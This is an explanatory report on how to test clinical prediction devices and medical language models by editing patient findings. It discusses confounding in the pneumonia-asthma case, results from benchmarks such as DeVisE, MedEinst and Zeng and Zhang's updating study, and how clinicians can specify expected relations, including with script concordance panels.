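The risk curve for heart rate was odd, with high risk at 10 to 30 beats a minute and at 125 to 200. The dataset recorded the rate as 0 for 91% of the patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. It contained no rates between 40 and 120. A tester who raised the rate from 70 to 110 would have been testing the model in a range where it had no training data, so a pass would not have been evidence that it had learned anything about heart rate.

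### One finding, two diseases

Pain that gets worse on breathing in makes a heart attack less likely, as the chest pain table shows, but makes an inflamed lining of the lung more likely. Tests that add this pain therefore need a separate relation for each disease, as do tests that raise the patient's age.

Berkowitz, Schultz and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of Cigarette Smoking on the Gastrointestinal Tract Inflammation* that smoking raises the risk of Crohn's disease and protects against ulcerative colitis, although both are inflammatory bowel diseases with similar symptoms. Changing "never smoked" to "smokes daily" should therefore raise the model's probability of Crohn's disease and lower its probability of ulcerative colitis.

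The relation for Crohn's disease may not hold everywhere. *Effect of smoking on the development and outcomes of inflammatory bowel disease*, a study from a hospital in Taiwan, found that 20.9% of patients with ulcerative colitis smoked, compared with 30.4% of matched controls. For Crohn's disease, it found 19.8% and 22.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the patients with colitis, smokers had fewer hospital admissions than non-smokers (1.6 compared with 2.5) but a higher death rate (16% compared with 4.9%). In that population, changing a colitis patient's record from non-smoker to smoker would need to lower the output of a device that predicts admissions and raise the output of one that predicts deaths.

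When a device returns a list of diagnoses whose probabilities add up to 100%, a finding that raises one probability must lower at least one other. Suppose a device gives disease A 20%, disease B 30% and everything else 50%, and a new finding is six times as common in A as in any of the others. The probabilities should become 60%, 15% and 25%. The probability of B halves, although the finding is no less common in B than in the remaining diseases. An invariance relation requiring B's probability to stay the same would therefore fail a correct device.

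### A higher score and the same action

In one case, de Alencar and colleagues consider a 75-year-old man with crushing chest pain. Before his ECG, they put the probability of a blocked artery at 46%. A normal ECG lowered the estimate to 17%. Two further blood tests then showed rising troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the estimate went up to 55%.

All three figures lie between the 10% threshold for catheterisation and the 75% threshold for giving clot-dissolving drugs when catheterisation is unavailable. A device that used these thresholds should have changed its probability substantially twice while keeping the same recommendation. A relation that required a new recommendation after the troponin results would have wrongly failed that device.

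De Alencar and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and the man's cardiologists ordered a CT scan first, which showed a blocked artery. Under a hospital policy that catheterised only above 50%, the rise from 17% to 55% should have changed the action. A threshold relation therefore has to specify its threshold. The source case also has to start below the most urgent triage level, because a device cannot raise a patient above it.

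Sometimes a patient at higher risk should get less treatment. Widespread cancer, for example, raises a patient's risk of dying but may make a major operation pointless. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, warns that a high predicted risk doesn't show that a particular therapy will help.

### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana and colleagues recount, neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

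Another model on the project learned human-readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about this. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

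The rule that asthma lowered risk was accurate for past patients, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept patients with asthma safe. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. It could have corrected that rule, but not others it didn't know about, such as a similar one for pregnant women. It therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

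Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Their new model added together the values from a separate curve for each of 46 features and from ten terms for pairs of features. The total is the logarithm of the odds, so a one-point rise in a curve multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the alternatives they tried on these data. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned this about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause.

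A perturbation test could have found the asthma problem in a neural network without anyone inspecting its internals. The tester adds "history of asthma" to each record and checks whether the estimate falls. But the tester has to think of testing asthma first, and the 1990s team learned of the problem from a readable rule. The specification would need a relation for every condition that leads doctors to treat patients more intensively.

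Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term is deleted, the estimate no longer responds to asthma, so the model still fails a relation that requires a rise. Redrawing the term satisfies the relation, but no one can tell from the data how large the rise should be. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could move the error to another of the 46 features, such as wheezing, so a tester should then edit wheezing as well.

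### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

"Risk of death" can mean several things when some patients will receive treatment after the prediction. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish four in *Prediction meets causal inference*. The table applies them to asthma with invented figures. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma go straight to intensive care, and that 4% die with intensive care and 12% without it. Among those with asthma, 95% go straight to intensive care, and 8% die with it and 20% without it. Assume that chance decides who goes within each group.

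| What the output means | Without asthma | With asthma | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death under usual care | 11.2% | 8.6% | Down |
| Death or intensive care | 20.8% | 96.0% | Up |
| Death without having reached intensive care | 10.8% | 1.0% | Down |
| Death if nobody received intensive care | 12.0% | 20.0% | Up |

All eight figures describe the same patients correctly. A hospital deciding whom to admit to intensive care needs the last row, because it must know what would happen without that care. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that the other three rows also become inaccurate once a hospital uses them to change who gets treated. If the hospital sent every patient with asthma home because of the 8.6% figure, 20% of them would die.

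The risk without treatment is difficult to estimate from records because researchers need data on everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, as well as enough untreated patients of each kind. If nearly everyone with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain almost no untreated asthma patients from whom to estimate the 20% risk. Withholding care from some patients to measure it would be unethical.

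This is a problem for one of Wu and colleagues' planned checks, which would confirm the direction of each relation by looking for a correlation in hospital data. In the pneumonia data, that check would have confirmed "asthma lowers the risk" and ruled out the relation needed for the admission decision. Agreement with past data supports a relation only if the device's output is meant to describe past care.

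Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they get. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) object to the claim that prediction models are futile or harmful unless they are causal, because the models are meant to predict an outcome from a patient's characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause it. This defence no longer holds once someone uses the prediction to decide on treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Treatment Drop-in* that offering treatment to the patients with the highest scores assumes that the score is their risk without treatment.

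The mismatch can also change how far an output moves without changing its direction. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers used data from people who were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol, at first, but ignored whether they started later. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that British guidelines recommend considering a statin when the score is above 10%. If people with high cholesterol were more likely to start taking statins, the data will understate how much high cholesterol raises risk without treatment. A tester who raises the cholesterol in a case may then see the score rise too little to cross 10%.

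A misunderstanding about the output may also explain a result in Wu and colleagues' pilot study. They trained three models on a public dataset of 303 heart patients from Cleveland and tested them on 61. Raising a patient's ST depression, an ECG sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, should not lower the probability of heart disease, but it did in 77% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models contradict clinical knowledge. They also report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, whereas the dataset's original documentation gives 139 of 303, or 46%. A widely copied version of the file has the two labels reversed. If they used that version, their models were estimating the probability of a healthy heart, which should fall as ST depression rises.

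## Do language models move when the findings do?

When a tester changes a vital sign, a language model usually moves its estimate of the patient's risk in the right direction, though less often when the vital sign is in a full hospital note than when it is in a short list of measurements. A model that passes this test may still be nearly useless at predicting which patients will deteriorate.

### Vital signs in 1,001 intensive-care patients

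The near-constant model described earlier comes from *DeVisE*, a benchmark by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues. They took 1,001 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one Boston hospital, and cut each discharge summary down to what doctors knew on admission to intensive care. They also made a template version that listed only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. They changed one item at a time, making 166,731 edits, 85% of them to vital signs. Eight models used each version to predict whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the patient would stay in intensive care.

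To decide which way an edit should move the prediction, the researchers sorted the values of each vital sign into bands. These are four of the six:

| Vital sign | Very low | Low | Normal | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 1–40 | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–200 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1–70 | 71–89 | 90–119 | 120–139 | 140–220 |
| Breaths a minute | 1–8 | 9–11 | 12–20 | 21–24 | 25–50 |
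| Oxygen saturation (%) | 1–91 | 92–95 | 96–100 | – | – |

A normal value has a severity of 0, a low or high value 1, and a very low or very high value 2. Raising the heart rate from 89 to 120 increases the severity from 0 to 2, so the predicted probability of death should rise. The reverse edit should lower it. The *correct direction* score is the share of edits after which the prediction moved the right way by any amount. Predictions that moved at random would score about 50%.

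The table shows the results for predicting death. The last two columns average sensitivity and specificity, so a worthless device scores 50%. (They assume that the paper's "recall" is a plain average over the two classes, as its figures for the near-constant model suggest.)

| Model | Correct direction, full notes | Correct direction, templates | Sensitivity and specificity, full notes | Sensitivity and specificity, templates |
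|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B | 73.1% | 90.1% | 58% | 63% |
| Meditron3-Phi4-14B | 69.8% | 90.9% | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 72.4% | 90.7% | 69% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.5% | 88.3% | 73% | 59% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 54.8% | 82.4% | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 69.7% | 89.7% | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6% | 82.4% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.9% | 88.3% | 73% | 59% |
| Average | 67.1% | 87.9% | 69% | 58% |

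The paper's discussion gives the average direction score on templates as 87.5%, but the eight rows average 87.9%. For length of stay, the averages were 65.2% on full notes and 81.0% on templates. GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.2% on the templates for that task, about what random guessing would give.

On average, the predicted category changed after 4.4% of edits to full notes and 21.9% of edits to templates. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that a model given only a template has to rely on the vital signs, while the rest of the text in a full note dilutes their influence, which would explain the difference.

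Dilution is a weaker explanation for movements in the wrong direction, because a long medical history doesn't make a dangerous oxygen saturation reassuring. Very small movements could be in the wrong direction by chance, but the three models that moved least also had the three highest direction scores on full notes. The full note may also have still described the old value in words. If a tester raises a patient's breathing rate to 40 and the next line still describes her as "breathing comfortably", the model receives conflicting information.

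The direction scores also mean less because the outputs moved so little. Phi4-14B had the best direction score on full notes, but its predicted category changed after only 0.9% of edits, and the researchers' measure of how far its probabilities shifted rounds to 0.00. On most full notes, the model would probably fail a relation that required a minimum rise in risk.

The researchers did not define a correct direction of change for age, gender or ethnicity. Older age lengthened the predicted stay in every model. Where the effects of gender and ethnicity were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white, Asian and Pacific patients.

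### When the severity scale is wrong

Some of the output changes this test counted as wrong may have been right, because the scale fits blood pressure badly and blood pressure accounts for 44% of the vital-sign edits.

The average patient had a systolic pressure of 129, which is high on the scale, so lowering it to 95 counts as an improvement and should reduce the predicted risk of death. But the same change is a warning sign on the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to detect deterioration and which the researchers list among their sources. A pressure of 129 scores no points, while 95 scores two. A model that predicted a higher risk after this edit would fail the test even though its prediction was consistent with the warning score.

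The scale also gives very low and very high values the same severity, as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. A systolic pressure of 60 usually means shock, while many older people live with 145, but both have a severity of 2. Replacing 145 with 60 therefore counts as no change. Under the paper's formula, a model passes such an edit only if its prediction stays exactly the same. Scores near 90% would be almost impossible if these edits counted, so the researchers probably left them out.

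Other edits were too easy because the researchers drew values evenly from each band. The lowest saturation band ran from 1% to 91%, so more than half of its values were below 50%. A model that reacts to a saturation of 30% may not react to a fall from 96% to 91%, the kind of change ward staff need to catch early.

### Evidence that arrives over time

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how a model revises its estimate when new measurements arrive. They also used MIMIC-IV, choosing 1,000 patients who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 who did not, matched on sex, approximate age and type of unit. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, a model estimated each patient's probability of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours. From the second estimate on, it also received its previous estimate.

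The controlled edits changed the new breathing rate, oxygen saturation and oxygen flow together, while keeping the earlier measurements and the previous estimate fixed. They were run on one model, Qwen3-8B, at 4,545 points in the patients' stays.

| Strength of the edit | Breaths a minute | Saturation (points) | Oxygen flow (litres a minute) | Average rise after worsening (points) | Average fall after improvement (points) |
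|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.2 | 25.6 |

Worsening evidence raised the model's estimate in 97.3% to 99.9% of cases, depending on its strength, and improving evidence lowered it in 86.8% to 91.9%. Stronger evidence moved the estimate at least as far as weaker evidence in 99.9% of the worsening cases and 97.6% of the improving ones.

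Two controls tested whether the model was reacting merely to extra text. Repeating the old measurements moved the estimate by 0.74 points on average and left it unchanged in 97% of cases. The neutral control didn't move it at all, but this was an easy test because the model was told that no new measurements were available. A real but irrelevant finding, such as a sore knee, would have been a harder test.

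Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model responds more strongly to deterioration than to recovery. Part of the difference arises because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When they divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, the difference reversed slightly for subtle edits but remained for moderate and strong ones.

Their correction does not account for another limit, in the measurements themselves. A patient with a saturation of 97% can lose seven points but gain only three, and slowing a normal breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute would not be an improvement. For patients whose breathing was already close to normal, the improving edits contained less evidence than the worsening ones, so a smaller fall, or none, may be correct.

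The model's new estimate depended heavily on what it was told its previous estimate had been. Zeng and Zhang kept the current measurements the same and gave the previous estimate as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average, nearly as much as a moderate worsening in breathing did. When they repeated the test for vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

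A doctor who hears that a colleague put the risk at 90% might reasonably suspect that the colleague saw something that isn't in the notes. The device's own earlier estimate gives no reason to suspect missing information if it came from measurements that are still in the record, so clinicians could write an invariance relation requiring the output to stay the same when only that estimate changes. When the researchers warned the model in the prompt that its earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated, the pull towards that estimate weakened by 1.3 points, but the average error grew slightly.

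Showing a model its previous estimate can reduce accuracy even when nobody has edited anything. Giving Qwen3-8B its real previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error increased by 0.4 to 3.6 points in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang compared on this question.

### Correct movement and poor prediction

On the same patients, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.545 without its previous estimate, barely better than chance. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.281. Predicting 50% for every patient would have scored better, at 0.25.

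A model can do this badly and still pass nearly every directional test because the test compares each patient only with herself. Suppose a device's output is the sum of two parts: g(v), which depends on the vital sign v that the tester edits, and h, which depends on everything else about the patient. The change after an edit is:

- [g(v′) + h] − [g(v) + h] = g(v′) − g(v)

All of the device's errors about the rest of the patient are in h, which cancels. For example, suppose two patients have true risks of 10% and 40%, and the device estimates 60% and 30%. If a fall in saturation adds ten percentage points to each estimate, the device passes both tests but still ranks the patients in the wrong order.

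The results of Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues fit this explanation. On full notes, Phi4-14B had the best direction score and the worst average of sensitivity and specificity, while OpenBioLLM-70B had the worst direction score and the best average. Replacing full notes with templates raised the direction score from 67.1% to 87.9% but lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity from 69% to 58%. Templates make a changed vital sign more prominent but omit most of the details that distinguish one patient from another.

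The AUROC of 0.545 probably understates what a model could do in practice, because matching the patients removed age and sex as clues and nobody had trained Qwen3-8B for the task. Zeng and Zhang were studying how estimates change, and they acknowledge that the predictions were poor. Still, a hospital buying the model might have thought it was good if it had seen only the directional results.

### Should an answer follow false evidence?

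All of these edits give the model false information about a real patient, and the model passes by treating it as true. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models will accept what they read.

The study started with 203 questions about whether a treatment changes an outcome, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas. This gave 809 edited questions. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether the outcome with the treatment was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

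The models mostly gave the answer that was right for the original treatment, whatever replaced it. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped little, and even with it the edits raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. The models had some relevant knowledge, because they chose "uncertain" more often when they saw the question without the trial reports. With the reports, up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances showed no sign of doubt.

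Mo and colleagues don't say how a model should respond in every such case. The right relation depends on what the user wants to know:

| Replacement | "What do these trials report?" | "Should my patient have this?" |
|---|---|---|
| An invented word | Same answer | Find out what it is first |
| An unrelated medicine | Same answer | Check the trials first |
| A bowling ball | Same answer, with a warning that the text must be wrong | No |
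| A toxic dose of cocaine | Same answer, with a warning | No |

An invented word looks just like the name of a new drug. A device that couldn't summarise trials of unfamiliar drugs would be useless for new treatments, so following the evidence is correct in that row. Excluding everything poisonous would also be too crude, since arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia.

The questions in this test asked what the studies showed, so a model that answered "higher" for a bowling ball had read the text correctly. Its mistake was to give no warning. Whether the same models would recommend the treatment to a patient is a more important question, and testing that requires asking them for a recommendation.

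False evidence can appear in an ordinary record too. If a patient is chatting to the nurse while the monitor shows an oxygen saturation of 20%, the sensor has probably slipped off the patient's finger. A good device would prompt for another reading before raising its estimate of the patient's risk of death. It might then fail a test that scores only whether the estimate moves in the expected direction.

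### When there is enough evidence to answer

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, studied whether models choose a diagnosis at the point where they have enough findings to support it. They split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point at which the findings ruled out all but one diagnosis, which was finding 21 on average. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 of the cases and judged 94% of them accurate.

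The nine models included several released in 2026. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered too early in 36.6% of cases. Switching on its reasoning mode raised that rate to 94.1% and lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 36.8%. When the researchers blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to make the diagnosis and failed because they answered too early.

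Feng and colleagues also reordered the findings that came before the marked point, which changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. The order should not matter to a device that reads the whole record before it answers, but a device that stops after five findings will see a different five when the order changes. Stopping early doesn't explain all the changes, since many outcomes also differed when the model answered only after receiving sufficient evidence in both orders.

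In another test, the researchers added a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Strongly misleading findings lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak ones, and the models still gave too much weight to the wrong diagnosis after receiving all the other evidence. The researchers count any extra belief in the wrong diagnosis as harm, which is too strict early in a case. If a patient with a heart attack also has a fever, a sensible doctor considers infection for a while. The result is more worrying after the marked point, when earlier findings had already excluded the alternative.

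Claude Opus 4.8, another model from 2026, made the opposite mistake. It was right in only 34.2% of all cases, mostly because it never answered in 59.8% of them. It was right in about 85% of the cases it did answer. The researchers then gave it reference material on how to tell similar diseases apart and added a second check that each diagnosis had to pass before it became final. Accuracy over all cases rose to 85.3%, and the share of outcomes that changed with the order of the findings fell from 44.5% to 2.9%. Testing only the model by itself may therefore reveal little about a product built around it.

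### Taking away the decisive evidence

If a diagnosis depends on one finding, replacing that finding should change the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,383 pairs of cases. The edited case in each pair replaces the findings that favored the original diagnosis over its closest rival with findings that favor the rival, and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

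They measured how often a model that had diagnosed the source case correctly gave the same diagnosis after the edit. They report that repeating the original diagnosis was a severe problem across 17 models, including ones with high accuracy on the source cases. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings. In others, it mentioned them but didn't work out what they implied, or gave reasons to dismiss them.

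Medical images allow a cleaner test because a tester can swap the whole image and keep the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. The answer had to stay the same if both patients had the finding or both lacked it, and had to change if only one had it. The table covers questions that the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray.

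| System | Answers that changed when they should not | Answers that changed when they should |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often in both columns, which means that its answers were affected by the new picture but not by the finding. Apart from small differences in which cases count, the gap between the columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, so it is 0 for any model that always gives the same answer.

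Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, a language model given no images scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of the X-ray where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three language models that used the image. A black box of the same size in a corner changed 3.0% to 9.8%. The image-only classifier changed just 6.3% of its answers when the finding was covered, so a low rate doesn't show that a model mostly ignored the finding. Other signs of the disease often remain visible around the box. The expected answer is also unclear, because hiding a finding doesn't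 make the patient healthy. A careful radiologist would say that part of the lung was missing from the image. Swapping the X-ray is therefore a better directional test than covering part of it.

Models may rely less on the image when they also have text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) paired X-rays with clinical histories. Replacing the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis overturned only 2.0% to 15.5% of correct answers. Misleading text overturned far more of them, and leading commercial models showed the same pattern.

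Removing a whole source of information gives less clear results. In *MedReaMM* (2026), every model diagnosed less accurately when the researchers removed the medical record, the images or the captions, so each source contributed to accuracy. In *ModaLens* (2026), by contrast, adding the image to a written report lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity from 77.0% to 71.7%. The correct answers in that test came from the reports, so a real finding that the report had missed would have counted as an error if a model identified it.

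Adding an image can also make a model violate an invariance relation. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) asked three leading models to describe a clinical photograph, then added an X-ray that suggested a different finding. The description should have stayed the same because the photograph hadn't changed, but the models sometimes described signs that matched the X-ray and weren't in the photograph.

### Untested edits and devices

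The studies by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues and by Zeng and Zhang used patients from the same Boston hospital and tested no models from 2026. Their directional edits covered vital signs and oxygen supply, but not a rising creatinine, a new drug or a nurse's remark that the patient "doesn't look right". They ran general-purpose and medical language models on prompts written for research, so we can infer little from their results about the warning systems that hospitals have installed.

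Neither team checked whether the estimates changed by as much as the evidence justified. Qwen3-8B raised its estimate by 16.4 points when breathing became slightly worse, which could be about right or far too much. Comparing such changes with likelihood ratios, or with doctors' estimates for the same edited patients, would help show which. The tests also didn't use a hospital's own threshold for action, so they can't show how often a correct change would have led someone to go to the patient.

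Another gap in the evidence is how models respond when one decisive finding is deleted from a written case. *MedEinst* replaces that finding with one for a rival disease, which gives the model a new answer to switch to. After a deletion, the model would have to become less certain and perhaps ask for the missing test. This may be harder for a model that tends to answer before it has enough evidence.

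## How do clinicians write the list of relations in advance?

Clinicians go through each of the device's inputs and decide how each change a tester might make should affect each output. They finish the list before anyone runs the device on an edited case, because people who have seen an output can usually find a reason to accept it. If the device lowered a man's estimated risk after a tester raised his recorded pulse, a clinician who knew the result might suggest that the man was only nervous, and nobody would record a failure.

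### The steps

Suppose a hospital wants to test a device that advises emergency doctors about patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The work has six steps:

1. Write down who will use the device, for which patients and at what point in their care, and name each output that the test will compare.
2. List every input the device reads.
3. For each edit and each output, choose an invariance relation, a directional relation or "unspecified".
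4. Record the conditions under which the relation holds, its tolerance or minimum movement, its source, any exceptions and the harm a failure could do.
5. Check the list for contradictions, then freeze it before anyone sees an output.
6. Date every later change and give the reason for it.

The device in this example recommends the patient's next test and estimates the probability of an embolism, so every edit needs two entries, one for each output, and they may differ. The intended use also limits which edits make sense. A doctor can examine a patient's leg for swelling but a receptionist can't, so a relation about a swollen leg belongs in the list only if doctors use the device.

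The developer has to supply the list of inputs, since clinicians can't see what the software reads. The list may include the name of the ward, the time of the note or the device's own earlier estimate, which strongly influenced the new one in Zeng and Zhang's study. Each input needs at least one edit or a written reason for leaving it out. Blank fields are easy to overlook. If a tester deletes the pulse, the device's best response may be to prompt the user for it, and the clinicians have to decide whether they expect that.

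Clinicians can label an edit "unspecified" to avoid a difficult decision, so the specification should give the number of unspecified edits alongside the number of relations. Testers can still run the unspecified edits and describe what the device did.

Clinicians should set the tolerance by asking how large a change in the device's output would matter to the patient. If they base it on how much the output varies, an erratic device will get an easier test than a steady one.

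The entry for harm should cover errors in both directions. A device that fails to recommend a scan may leave a clot untreated, while one that recommends too many scans exposes healthy people to radiation. Testers can use this entry to decide which failures to investigate first and which relations need the most cases.

The team freezes the list by saving it with a date and version number, recording the device version, and giving a copy to someone with no stake in the result. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends similar precautions for clinical studies of AI devices. Developers should write the study protocol and statistical plan before the study begins, and should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. The guidance also recommends that their report name the protocol version and justify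 any repeated test or departure from the plan.

Clinicians can still be right to change the list after the run. They may have required the device's probability of embolism to rise when a fever is added to the case, and later realise that a fever also makes a chest infection more likely. They can withdraw the relation, but the team should leave it in the document, marked as withdrawn, and report the results with and without it. The clinicians who decide whether a relation was wrong should see the two versions of the case but not the device's outputs.

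### Where a relation gets its authority

| Authority | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Which action to recommend | Covers typical patients, and changes from time to time |
| Validated score | Which findings count, and in which direction | Gives no points for anything outside its own list |
| Published likelihood ratio | How far a probability should move | Often imprecise, and missing for most findings |
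| Expert panel | Findings that the other three leave out | Expensive, and the members may share a mistake |

A guideline is usually the best authority for a recommended action, because the hospital's doctors already follow it. For embolism in England, the guideline is *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020) from NICE, which sets clinical standards for the National Health Service. NICE expects clinicians to take its recommendations fully into account alongside the patient's needs and preferences, but they aren't mandatory. A relation based on the guideline therefore needs a source case with no unusual features that would justify a different decision.

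A validated score assigns points to clinical findings, and researchers have tested it on patients other than those they used to build it. It gives the direction in which each item should move the output, but often only in steps. For example, a score that adds points for a pulse above 100 adds the same number at 101 and at 150. Clinicians who want the estimated probability to be higher at 150 need another source for that relation.

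In the pneumonia data, treatment made asthma look protective. A score for diagnosing an embolism avoids this problem because later treatment doesn't affect whether the patient has a clot when the doctor sees him.

Of the four sources, only published likelihood ratios directly give how much the output should change. Clinicians should use the end of the confidence interval closer to 1 as the minimum change, which is 1.8 for pain in both arms.

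Two authorities may disagree, for example when a score ignores a finding that every specialist considers important. The team can often resolve this by using different authorities for different outputs. If the hospital's guideline relies on the score, adding the finding should not change the recommended test, but a panel can still require the probability to rise.

Each entry also needs the edition and date of its source, because the source may change. For example, the American equation for estimating kidney function no longer includes race.

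### Script concordance

Medical schools have a method for finding out what a panel thinks of a new finding. A *script concordance test* gives a short case and a hypothesis, adds one piece of information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. An item for the embolism device might go as follows:

> A 44-year-old man has coughed up blood three weeks after a knee operation. You are considering a pulmonary embolism. You then find that his left calf is swollen and tender. How does this change the likelihood of an embolism?

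The answer is a number from −2 to +2:

- −2: much less likely
- −1: less likely
- 0: no change
- +1: more likely
- +2: much more likely

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives guidelines for writing and scoring such items. The score depends on how closely a student's answers agree with those of an expert panel. Usually, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine of 15 experts chose +2 and six chose +1, a student gets 1 point for +2, 0.67 for +1 and nothing for any other answer.

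McCoy and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) turned script concordance into a public benchmark for language models. According to PCMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the benchmark has 750 questions from ten datasets in several specialties. Some concern a treatment or a test instead of a diagnosis.

AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often scored below senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training), which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. On the five-point scale, an overconfident model would choose +2 where most of the panel chose +1.

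ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* mentions that the models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to revise their conclusions when the patient's information changed. In a perturbation test, the first fault would break invariance relations and the second would break directional relations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is better evidence of what to test for than of how well a current model would do.

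A good score on such a benchmark can't replace a perturbation test. Script concordance records the model's stated opinion of a finding, whereas a perturbation test compares the device's output with and without that finding. A model could answer "+2" when asked about a swollen calf and still barely change its estimate when the same words appear halfway down a long note.

The panel's ratings are more useful than the models' scores for writing a specification. An item, like an edit, adds one piece of information to a fixed case, so clinicians can rate the planned edits on the five-point scale. The team can then convert the ratings into relations using a rule it has set beforehand.

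### When the panel splits

Suppose ten clinicians rate four additions to the case of the man who coughed up blood. The votes are invented.

| New information | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left calf swollen and tender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1.7 | Must rise |
| His daughter drove him to hospital | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Must stay the same |
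| Nine-hour flight last week | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Must not fall |
| Temperature of 38.5 °C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Unspecified |

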